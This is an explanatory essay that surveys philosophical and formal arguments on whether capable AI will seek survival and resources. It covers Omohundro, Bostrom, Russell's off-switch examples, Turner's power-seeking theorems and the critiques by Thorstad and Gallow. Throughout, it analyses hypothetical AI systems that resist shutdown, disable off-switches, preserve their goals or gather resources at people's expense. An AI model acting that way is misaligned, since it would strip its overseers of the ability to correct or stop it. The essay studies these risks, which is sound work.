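# Can Probability Show That Future AI Will Seek Its Own Survival and More Resources?

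## What the claim says and where the argument comes from

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a capable enough AI will almost certainly try to keep running and gain more resources, whatever its other goals are. Those goals could be almost anything, such as curing a disease, winning at chess or calculating the digits of pi. Nearly all of them are easier to reach if the AI keeps running, and easier still if it has more computing power, energy and money. On this view, one can predict that a future AI will seek survival and resources while knowing almost nothing about its goals.

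If that is right, it weakens the most natural answer to worries about a misbehaving AI, which is that somebody can unplug it. An AI that wanted to keep running would have a reason to stop them, even if its builders had given it a harmless task and had not programmed in a survival instinct.

The prediction covers three things an AI might seek for itself: longer operation, more running copies, or more resources. "Greater existence" is a convenient name for any of them, but an AI may seek one without the others. A program with a thousand running copies loses little when one stops, so it may have less reason to keep any particular copy going. An AI with a job to finish by Friday may need to run only until Friday. Another AI might gather money and computing power, then hand it all to a successor that shares its goals. Evidence that AI systems will seek resources is therefore not yet evidence that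 they will resist shutdown or copy themselves.

The prediction also comes in different strengths, which are easily confused. The strongest version is that every capable AI will inevitably seek greater existence. A single possible exception refutes this, and exceptions are easy to invent, such as an AI whose only goal is its own shutdown. A more modest version is that an AI is more likely than not to seek greater existence. The weakest is that it will do so more often than chance would suggest. If an agent has ten options, chance gives each of them 10%, so an option with a probability of 15% beats chance even though the agent will probably do something else. Versions of the prediction can also differ in how much they expect the AI to seek. An AI that asks for a little more memory to finish a calculation is seeking resources, but the worry is about AI systems that seek survival or resources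 to a degree that endangers people.

### Final goals and the chess robot

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because doing so helps achieve a final goal. Someone who saves money to visit a sister abroad wants the money instrumentally, and would lose that reason to save if the visit were cancelled. The argument about AI concerns instrumental goals, so it does not require an AI to fear death.

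The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its modern form in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argued that certain "drives" will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. The argument starts from economics. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the same paper, describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such an agent would travel in circles, using up time and energy without ever being better off by its own standards, and a clever rival could take its money at each step. An AI that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove flaws of this kind. If it removed them all, it would act as a maximizer of expected utility. It would rate how good each outcome is, weight the ratings by probability, and choose the action with the highest total.

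Suppose such a maximizer has a single goal, winning chess games. If someone unplugs it, it plays no more chess, so any action that lets this happen scores very low, and it will try to prevent it. More computing power would improve its play, and Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that money would buy chess books and tutors, so it will seek both. Copies on other machines would let the chess continue if one machine were damaged. On Omohundro's account, each copy would usually still guard itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to chess than of anyone else's. The goal gives no weight to people who get hurt along the way.

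Omohundro uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so the conclusion allows for exceptions. The 2013 piece recommends counteracting these drives with cooperative goals and laws. The chess robot is dangerous partly because chess is its only goal.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) then turned the reasoning into two named theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so nearly every combination of the two is possible. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which can serve any end. A brilliant planner could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Even if there are moral truths that would move any being who fully grasped them, a machine might plan superbly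 without ever grasping them. But the thesis only concerns which combinations are possible, so it leaves open which ones anyone is likely to build.

Orthogonality makes the behavior of an advanced AI look unpredictable. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, restores some predictability. It holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals. Bostrom's definition begins with the claim that some things would make an agent more likely to reach its goal, across many different goals and circumstances. He then adds, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Much of the argument depends on whether this second claim follows from the first.

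Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future has a reason to survive, because it can usually do something to advance the goal if it still exists. His case for resources is more ambitious. With mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any purpose, and self-replicating space probes would let an AI colonize much of the universe after one successful launch. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep rechecking the count, if it had no better use for those resources.

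Both points come with qualifications. Agents that lack the technology to expand easily may find expansion not worth the effort, and Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how powerful rivals would change the calculation. For software that can copy itself, the survival of any one copy may matter less than the survival of something with the same goals. Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most adults have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

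### Fetching the coffee

The best-known version of the argument is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) credits this line to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the paper. In lecture slides, Russell expands it into a chain of reasoning that ends with a robot disabling its off-switch.

Russell gave a more exact version in a public argument with other AI researchers, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his toy model, an agent gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The solution that earns the most reward includes pressing the button, although the model contains no hatred or survival instinct.

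Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied that the robot's interest in survival ends once it has served the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would leave safeguards out of the objective. Tony Zador, LeCun's co-author on the article that started the argument, objected that attacking humans is risky because they may retaliate. Russell correctly answered that pressing the button is optimal in the model as defined, but Zador was asking whether the model resembles the world. A button that removes all opposition without any downside is a large assumption.

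Russell had also told a magazine that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* describes an exception, a robot that wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. Let $U$ be the value to the human of the robot's planned action, and let shutdown have the value 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is $E[U]$. If it waits for the human's decision, a rational human will allow the action only when $U$ is positive, so the expected value is $E[\max(U, 0)]$, which is never lower. Suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6, so the robot does better to let the human decide whether to switch it off.

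This depends on the human choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that a robot has a reason to bypass the switch if it is certain of its goal and expects the human to make mistakes. So the coffee argument is strongest for a machine that is certain of a fixed goal, the kind Russell was warning about, and it does not cover every goal a machine could have.

### The argument in steps

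Put together, the reasoning runs like this:

1. A capable AI could have any of a vast range of final goals.
2. For most of those goals, greater existence would help to achieve them.
3. So most agents with such goals would pursue greater existence.
4. So the AI that people actually build will probably pursue greater existence.

Step 1 is orthogonality, step 2 is the usefulness claim, and step 3 is the pursuit claim. The pursuit claim is stronger because it is about what agents would do after weighing costs, risks and their other goals. The argument has two gaps, one between steps 1 and 2 and the other between steps 2 and 3.

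### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes Bostrom's inference that agents are likely to pursue something because it would help them achieve most goals. Being a billionaire would help most people get most of what they want, but hardly anyone sets out to become one. Gallow says the wealth isn't worth the time it would take to secure, even ignoring the chance of failure. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the agent must give up to pursue it, how likely it is to work, what happens if it fails, and what else the agent could be doing. A robot that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources on the way, because that would delay the milk.

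Another philosopher, David Thorstad, points out that an action can serve some of an agent's goals and conflict with others. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says that money would serve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An AI may also have several final goals, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that even if survival serves one of them, it may not serve the whole set. Predicting the AI's behavior therefore requires specifying its goals and how much each one counts.

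Defenders can answer that gathering resources would cost a superintelligent AI much less than it costs people. Gallow responds that a cost is just something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls the costs low has already assumed something about the AI's desires. That seems right for some costs and less so for others. If gathering resources involves breaking a promise, that is a cost only if the AI minds breaking promises. But an AI whose probes bring back a thousand times the materials it spent on them has given up very little, for almost any goal that uses materials and is not urgent.

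The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a bolder answer. Its page *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals* argues that a realistic AI will have grown many strange goals, and that at least one of them is likely to benefit from factories or other large infrastructure. The site therefore treats it as an "easy call" that the AI will want to build a lot. A companion page, *Instrumental Convergence*, adds that some preferences are open-ended, so more resources would always be useful. Thorstad thinks that having many goals makes the prediction less secure, but on this account it makes the prediction more secure.

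Which of them is right depends on the AI's other goals. If the AI is indifferent to whatever its factories displace, one goal that calls for more resources is enough to make it expand. If some of its goals oppose the expansion, the outcome depends on how much weight they have, which can't be learned by counting goals.

Even if the pursuit claim is true, it does not show that an AI would be dangerous. Many people, Thorstad included, pursue money by earning a salary. Far fewer pursue it at great expense to others, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity, partly because most people find the idea unappealing. An argument for catastrophe also needs what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would seek greater existence to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Bostrom describes an AI that fits this claim. It values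 only the digits of pi and would turn on people as soon as it expected to get more digits that way. But this AI has no other goals to restrain it, and a catastrophe would badly set back many final goals. The argument therefore needs the further, strong premise that real AI systems will resemble the pi calculator in this respect.

### From most possible goals to the goal of this AI

A counting argument infers that the AI people build will probably pursue greater existence because most possible goals would lead an agent to do so. Even if the premise is true, the inference needs a reason to treat the actual AI as a random draw from the possibilities. Most possible arrangements of a thousand bricks are heaps of rubble, but most of what bricklayers build is not, because they do not pick arrangements at random.

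Bostrom lists other ways to predict what an advanced AI will want. If its designers can reliably give it the goal they choose, we can predict its goal by asking what they are likely to choose. If somebody creates it by copying a human brain in detail, it may inherit human motives. Convergent reasons allow some predictions "even without detailed knowledge" of the AI's goals. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that the AI's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, but notes the obvious worry that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the alternatives.

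This alone need not trouble a defender much. Someone might well train a robot to fetch coffee, which is the goal in Russell's example. Training supports the critic's case only if it favors goals that do not lead to the pursuit of greater existence, such as a goal that includes deference to people. It could also favor goals that lead to that pursuit more often than a random goal would. The proportion of all possible goals that lead to it therefore can't show what AI systems will pursue until someone connects that proportion to how the systems get their goals.

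The proportion of goals is also less clear than the slogans suggest. Bostrom refers in his definition to "a wide range" of goals, Omohundro in his talk to "almost all goals", and Russell to any goal. A wide range can still be a small minority, since a million goals is a wide range but only a tenth of one percent of a billion. If there are infinitely many possible goals, "most" has no meaning without a measure over goals, which is a rule for how much probability each goal receives. Some writers use the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing is known that favors one over another. Others have proved theorems about agents with randomly assigned rewards.

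### Other routes to the same conclusion

A counting argument can fail while its conclusion is true, and some reasons for expecting AI systems to seek survival and more resources do not involve counting possible goals. For example, researchers can put a trained model in a situation where it faces shutdown and observe what it does. Thorstad treats the inference from shutdown resistance in some current systems to shutdown resistance in some future ones as a separate argument, and thinks critics are unlikely to dispute it. He rejects the further inference to resistance when a catastrophe is at stake. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which tests trained models for such behavior, says the philosophical criticisms do not remove the safety concern but do change what the evidence has to show.

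Another argument is based on selection. If systems that happen to preserve or spread themselves last longer than others, they may come to predominate, whatever share of possible goals would lead to such behavior. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an article skeptical of machine self-preservation, distinguishes this evolutionary argument from instrumental convergence because the two reach similar conclusions from different premises, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

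## Theorems about agents with randomly assigned rewards

To claim that survival would serve most goals, one needs a way to count goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) provided one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They assigned a reward to each state in small imaginary worlds and asked what an ideal agent would do as the rewards moved among the states. They published the final theorems in 2021, and most later results of this kind build on them.

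The theorems use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which determines either the next state or a fixed probability for each possible next state. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent receives that number for every step it spends there.

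Later rewards may count for less. The discount rate, written $\gamma$, lies between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ times its size. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten points two steps away are worth 8.1 points now. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ considers only the next state's reward. In the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent is perfectly patient and considers only its average reward over an unlimited future.

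A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value from a starting state $s$ is the expected total of its discounted rewards:

$$V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\right]$$

An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value, written $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, so the agents in these theorems know exactly how their world works and never make a mistake. Shutdown is a state that leads only back to itself. It has a reward like any other state, and that reward can be high.

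### One shutdown state and n alternatives

The basic idea fits in a much simpler world. Suppose an agent makes a single choice and lives with it forever. It can enter the shutdown state or any one of $n$ other states, and it stays wherever it goes. Draw all $n+1$ rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. The best choice is whichever state got the highest reward. Before the draw nothing distinguishes one state from another, so each has the same chance of coming out on top:

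$$P(\text{shutdown is best})=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 3 alternatives, shutdown is best 25% of the time, so the agent avoids it 75% of the time. With 99 alternatives, the agent avoids shutdown 99% of the time. The shape of the distribution doesn't affect these percentages.

The agent usually avoids shutdown because shutdown is only one of 100 possible states, each with a 1% chance of being best. It is just as likely to avoid any one of the other 99.

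The result also depends on treating shutdown like every other state. Suppose an agent can choose shutdown or one of three alternatives, and all four rewards are drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. If the designers then add 1 to the reward for shutdown, the agent always shuts down, even though the alternatives outnumber shutdown three to one.

### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as its ability to achieve a range of goals from there. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over reward functions. Then

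$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

The formula averages the best value the agent could get over all the reward functions it might have. It subtracts the reward for the present state because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns a total over time into roughly an average per step, which keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

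Suppose the rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A shutdown state has power 1/2, because the agent will collect the same reward forever and the average reward is 1/2. If the agent can settle in either of two states, it will choose the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With three states, the average is 3/4. Each additional option increases power, but by less than the one before.

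### What "most" means

A result about one distribution would invite the reply that somebody had picked a convenient one. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted statements that hold for every distribution. They start with any reward function, or any distribution over reward functions, and form all the versions that result from permuting the rewards among the states. They call this collection an orbit, and they compare it to a body of voters. A quantity $f_1$ beats a quantity $f_2$ for "most" distributions, written $f_1 \geq_{\text{most}} f_2$, if in every orbit

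$$\#\{\mathcal{D}': f_1(\mathcal{D}')>f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\;\geq\;\#\{\mathcal{D}': f_1(\mathcal{D}')<f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}$$

"Most" here means "at least as many as the other way", so an even split is enough.

In a follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) imagine a version of Pac-Man with three outcomes: the ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. If the player values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 respectively, it runs straight into the ghost. But there are six ways to assign the three values to the outcomes, and four of them give the 10 to a fruit, so most assignments favor staying alive.

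The designers' bonus for shutdown works the same way. The bonus could go in four places, and the agent avoids shutdown in three of them, even though it is certain to shut down under the original rewards. The vote becomes an ordinary statement about probability in one case, when every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Permuting the rewards then leaves the distribution unchanged, so the orbit has only one member and the inequality holds for it.

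### The two theorems, and two rooms

To compare options, Turner and colleagues record how much discounted time an agent following each policy would spend in each state. Let $F(s)$ be the set of all records possible from state $s$. They say that $F(s)$ contains a copy of $F(s')$ if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every record in $F(s')$ into a record in $F(s)$. Roughly, the agent can do everything from $s$ that it could do from $s'$, but in different states.

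Their first main theorem is that an agent has more power where it has more options. Whenever $F(s)$ contains a copy of $F(s')$, the following holds at every discount rate:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)\geq_{\text{most}}\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)$$

The second is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose the futures that follow action $a$ contain a copy of the futures that follow action $a'$, and the agent can reach the states involved only by taking one of these two actions now. Write $P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)$ for the probability that $a$ is optimal. Then for every discount rate

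$$P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)\geq_{\text{most}}P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a',\gamma)$$

Their main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. It can't leave a room after entering. Each room has a doorway and two further places. On the right, the agent can stay in either place or move between them. On the left, it can stay in the lower place, but if it visits the upper place, it must go straight back.

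The right room contains a copy of the left room, plus an upper place where the agent can also settle. If a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, swapping the rewards of matching places in the two rooms makes going right better. Each reward function that favors the left therefore has its own partner that favors the right, so at least as many reward functions favor the right as favor the left.

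Going right can be optimal for more reward assignments than going left, because swapping rewards between the two sides does not always turn a preference for right into a preference for left. Suppose the upper place on the right is worth 10 per step, shutdown is worth 7, and everything else is worth 0. A patient agent goes right. If the 10 moves to the upper place on the left, the agent can collect it only every other step, for an average of 5, so it prefers to shut down.

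Shutdown needs a separate theorem because it doesn't exactly match the other options. An agent that shuts down starts collecting the reward for that state at once, while an agent that enters a room has to pass through the doorway first. Turner and colleagues solve this by considering a perfectly patient agent, to which a one-step delay doesn't matter. They prove that such an agent tends not to end up in any given lasting state, including shutdown, if it could reach others. In Thorstad's simplified restatement, shutdown ranks last at every discount rate, which is more than Turner and colleagues prove.

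In the two-room world with independent uniform rewards, shutdown is best for the patient agent about 24% of the time, close to the one in four in the simple case with three alternatives to shutdown.

As in the simple case, the theorem applies to every lasting state, including harmless ones. Idling in the middle of a room is a lasting state, and under most reward functions it is optimal for a robot to end up somewhere else. The robot can pass through the middle of the room on its way there, but it can't leave shutdown once it enters, so it has to avoid shutdown completely. In the full Pac-Man game, the player can reach thousands of lasting outcomes by staying alive, so avoiding an immediate death is optimal under most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real scoring system.

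### More power can be the worse choice

These results don't prove that ideal agents go where they have the most power. An appendix to the paper, which also appears in Turner's doctoral thesis, gives a counterexample. One action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another leads to a state with power 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

A simple layout produces these numbers. Suppose a patient agent could settle in any of three places, A, B and C, with independent uniform rewards. Going north takes it to A, where it can stay or continue to a hallway that leads to B and C. Going northeast takes it directly to the hallway. The agent can choose the best of three places from A, which therefore has power 3/4, but only the better of two from the hallway, which has power 2/3. But A is the best place only one time in three. Otherwise B or C is best,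 and going through A wastes a step in a worse place.

Power depends on how well an agent would do on average across goals, while the probability that an action is optimal depends on how many goals favor it. The usefulness claim is about something like average performance, but the pursuit claim depends on something like the number of goals that favor an action. The agent in this example has good reason to pass up power because gaining it would require a detour. Gallow makes the same point about becoming a billionaire.

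The definition also assumes that the agent can find its best policy. Some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but Turner and colleagues concede that it seems wrong to say you therefore have the power to win. They describe a world where one branch has more endings, but two of those endings each require the agent to find a single action among an astronomical number. The formula assigns more power to that branch, although an agent with realistic abilities would have more usable options on the other.

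### Resources, and agents that are not optimal

Turner and colleagues' theorems are about options and involve resources only indirectly. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a different model, which represents resources directly and divides the universe into regions. An agent values the state of each region separately and adds up the values. It also has a stock of resources, which it can use in one region to gain more for another.

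The main idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan that returns whatever resources it uses in a region and produces something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because they eventually return the energy it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent loses nothing by taking a compatible cheap lunch from a region to which it is indifferent. If the proceeds would let it do better elsewhere, then every optimal plan extracts resources from that region in some way. The agent will also take resources from a region it cares about if the proceeds are worth more to it elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

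The theorems apply to any agent that cares little enough about a region, but they do not establish how many agents are like that. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares then directed, nevertheless presents the work as being about strategies useful for "most possible ends". A goal drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never be exactly indifferent to anything, so what the theorems imply for random goals depends on the size of $c$.

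Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to people who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, agrees that they are unsurprising, since agents readily use up things they care little about, as he does when he grinds coffee beans. He also points out that in their main example somebody has to choose the number that represents the agent's concern for each region. If designers give the human region a large number, the agent will move resources into it from elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares anticipate this objection and reply that even an agent that cares about the human region would reshape it to suit its own values, which may not match what people want. That is a real worry about badly specified goals, but it comes from the mismatch in values, and the theorems don't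 establish how likely a mismatch is.

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that agents are optimal. They call a decision procedure with adjustable settings retargetable if rearranging the settings can redirect it from one outcome to others. Suppose that every setting that leads a procedure to choose death has $n$ rearrangements that lead it to choose survival, with no overlap between them. Then in every orbit, at least $n$ times as many settings favor survival as favor death, the same ratio as in the simple case, where the odds against shutdown are $n$ to 1. A procedure that chooses death whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

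Whether a real training method is retargetable has to be checked case by case. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which rewards are rare. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards could have sent it to another one. Changing the rewards probably could redirect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far better. Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power. They call part of this speculation. It requires assuming, for example, that different rewards in training give an agent different internal goals. Krakovna and Kramar later extended this line of work to trained agents.

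### Shutdown and disempowerment

Turner and colleagues suggest that a patient agent would generally stop people from switching it off if it physically could. They also conjecture, without proof, that such agents would accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. They acknowledge that nobody yet formally understands when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it away from others.

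Thorstad's first objection is this gap. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want to disempower humanity, but the theorems are about avoiding shutdown. Shutdown avoidance matters mostly later in the argument, where it would explain why people could not easily stop an AI that already had that aim. The formal notion of power doesn't help much either, because an agent gains power in this sense whenever it becomes better placed to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

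The theorems are directly about shutdown, so this objection is weaker if the question is only whether an AI would try to keep operating longer.

Even so, nobody in the two-room world tries to switch the agent off. Shutdown is just an option that the agent doesn't choose. Resisting people who want to shut it down would normally have drawbacks, and a perfectly patient agent ignores any drawback that is only temporary. The shutdown theorem therefore leaves out the drawbacks that separate the pursuit claim from the usefulness claim.

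### How an agent came by its values

Thorstad's deeper objection concerns the permutations. He describes an agent that assigns the values (3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1) to the eight states of the two-room world. The table shows these values beside two of their permutations.

| State | Original values | First permutation | Second permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left doorway | 0 | 0 | 0 |
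| Left room, one place | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Left room, other place | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Right doorway | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right room, one place | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right room, other place | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Best choice for a patient agent | Shut down | Go right | Go left |

The original agent prefers to shut down. It would go right if the 3 were swapped with a 1 from the right room, and left if the 3 were swapped with a 2 from the left room. For a patient agent, shutdown is the single best option in 321 of the 1,680 distinct arrangements of these eight numbers, or about 19%. But this agent's decision depends only on the values it has. Turner's informal account of the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, likewise presents them as a regularity across different goals, not as advice about when to seek power in pursuit of your own.

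The count supports a prediction only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements. Thorstad doubts this for any agent that learns its values reasonably well. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who enjoys robbing old ladies, but that does not mean he nearly became that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would increase the number of permutations that favor crime, but it would hardly make him more likely to commit one. He also describes a variant called Dreamland, in which a large set of harmless states replaces the shutdown state and reverses the count.

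Turner and colleagues saw part of this problem. They note that some permutations may be more likely than others to describe a real system, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that good reward functions may still be hard to find. That may be true, and a designer who wants a useful robot will probably not give shutdown the highest reward. But this is a claim about design and training, and it can't be derived by counting permutations. The same is true of Thorstad's confident claim that a superintelligent AI would learn enough morality to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. He has shown that counting permutations can't determine whether AI will seek survival and resources, but he hasn't shown that training will go well.

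### Turner's later view

Turner (2022) once drew a strong conclusion from his theorems, writing in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that because most goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". The more cautious 2021 paper included a warning that its results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

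In 2022, he had already expressed doubts about applying the theorems to trained systems. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli say they are speaking loosely when they treat a reward function as a description of a trained agent's goals. During training, reward adjusts the network that controls the agent's behavior, but this does not guarantee that the finished agent will try to maximize reward, especially in situations unlike those it trained on.

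Turner now regards his two papers on power-seeking as irrelevant counting arguments and regrets spending thousands of hours on the theorems. He thinks researchers wrongly assumed that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek reward, when reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. On this view, results about which reward functions favor survival describe ideal reward maximizers, and he sees no good reason to think training produces those.

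The proofs are still valid, but he no longer draws conclusions from them about the systems that people train. He does not claim that advanced AI will be safe, and he still worries about people who deliberately turn AI systems into autonomous agents and instruct them to complete large projects.

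## What decision theory predicts for an agent with random desires

The agents in Turner and colleagues' theorems receive a reward at every step of an endless process, but an AI's goals need not take that form. It might care only about whether a certain bridge gets built, or about how the whole of history turns out. Two philosophers have asked what decision theory, the theory of rational choice, predicts for agents with goals like these. Both assume the goals are random, but they disagree about survival. Gallow finds at most a 50% chance that such an agent will promote its own survival. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that survival is a convergent goal, under some idealizing assumptions.

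### Acts, plans and lotteries

Both assume, as Omohundro did, that the agent maximizes expected utility. Let a world be one complete way for things to turn out, let $D(W)$ be how well world $W$ satisfies the agent's desires, and let $P_A(W)$ be the probability of $W$ if the agent does $A$. The expected utility of $A$ is then

$$EU(A)=\sum_W P_A(W)\,D(W)$$

A decision tree shows a series of choices as branching paths, each ending in an outcome. At some forks the agent chooses the branch, and at others chance determines it. A plan specifies what the agent will do at each fork where it might have to choose. Once the agent has fixed a plan, the outcome depends only on chance, so each plan amounts to a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with their probabilities.

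### Even odds between any two plans

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns probabilities to its possible desires, subject to three conditions. Someone who knows nothing about Sia should expect every world to satisfy it equally well on average. Each world should be as likely to satisfy Sia more than that average by a given amount as to satisfy it less by the same amount. Learning how much Sia likes some worlds should give no information about how much it likes the others.

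He then tests the weakest version of the prediction, that Sia is more likely than chance to choose a particular act. With $n$ acts available, this means a probability above $1/n$.

His central result is that Sia is exactly as likely to prefer any act $A$ to any act $B$ as to prefer $B$ to $A$, provided the two have different expected consequences. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent random numbers, each distributed symmetrically around the same average. The sum is therefore distributed symmetrically around zero, so it is positive half the time. For example, Sia is equally likely to prefer a plan on which it survives or one on which it doesn't. The odds are also even between a plan that gathers resources and one that does not, and between a plan that improves Sia's intelligence and one that leaves it alone.

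When there are more than two acts, they need not all be equally likely to come out best, even if each act in any pair is equally likely to be the better one. Gallow proves only that each of $n$ acts has a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$ of coming out best, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. He finds three kinds of act that are more likely than others to come out best.

### Predictability, desires and choices

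Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single known world, while two others each lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. The value of each uncertain act is an average of four random numbers, so high and low values tend to cancel out. The certain act is more often very good and more often very bad. Only the best act gets chosen, so being very bad costs it nothing extra. If the values follow a normal distribution, Sia picks the certain act about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. In general, the spread of an act's expected utility is then proportional to

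$$\lVert P_A\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

which is 1 for the certain act and 1/2 for each of the others.

Gallow sees no reason to think this favors survival or self-improvement. An agent that makes itself smarter will find its own future choices harder to predict. If Sia is highly disruptive, the world may also be less predictable with it than without it. A world without people might be easier to predict, but a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they fought back.

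Sia also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it is about to choose between $a$ and $b$, and it can first adopt new desires that would make it choose $a$. If it changes its desires, it gets a world with $a$. If it keeps them, it can pick whichever it prefers of two other worlds, one with $a$ and one with $b$. If the values it assigns to the three worlds are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each world is best a third of the time, so Sia keeps its desires two times out of three. Gallow claims only that the probability is above one half, and expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, which is compatible with the agent tending to preserve them.

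The remaining bias is toward acts that allow more choices later. For example, in a game with five prizes, one a day, Sia must either take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's. It can get four of the five only by waiting on the first day, so if the values it assigns to the prizes are independent, it waits that day 80% of the time.

Gallow argues that this does not always favor survival, even though an agent that is switched off makes no more choices. Suppose Sia is playing Russian roulette. It can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round that kills it one time in six. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Nearly all the available plans start with a round of roulette, so a Sia that was equally likely to adopt any plan would probably risk its life.

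The example proves that the option with more choices is not always the one that keeps an agent alive, since the safe option here leaves Sia with nothing further to decide. But an AI that avoids shutdown would normally have plenty left to decide, so a bias toward more choices would often favor survival in practice. Gallow accepts that the option with more choices may also be the one that favors survival in particular decisions, but he denies that this happens reliably enough to support a general prediction.

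### Actions that pay off later

Jeremy Gillen, commenting on a draft of the paper, objected that its models contain no actions that put Sia in a better position for later, which are the actions instrumental convergence is about. Gallow replied in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies* that he wanted to prove things about every decision rather than about one model. An agent that fixes its whole plan at the start makes a single choice among plans, so his result about pairs applies to it.

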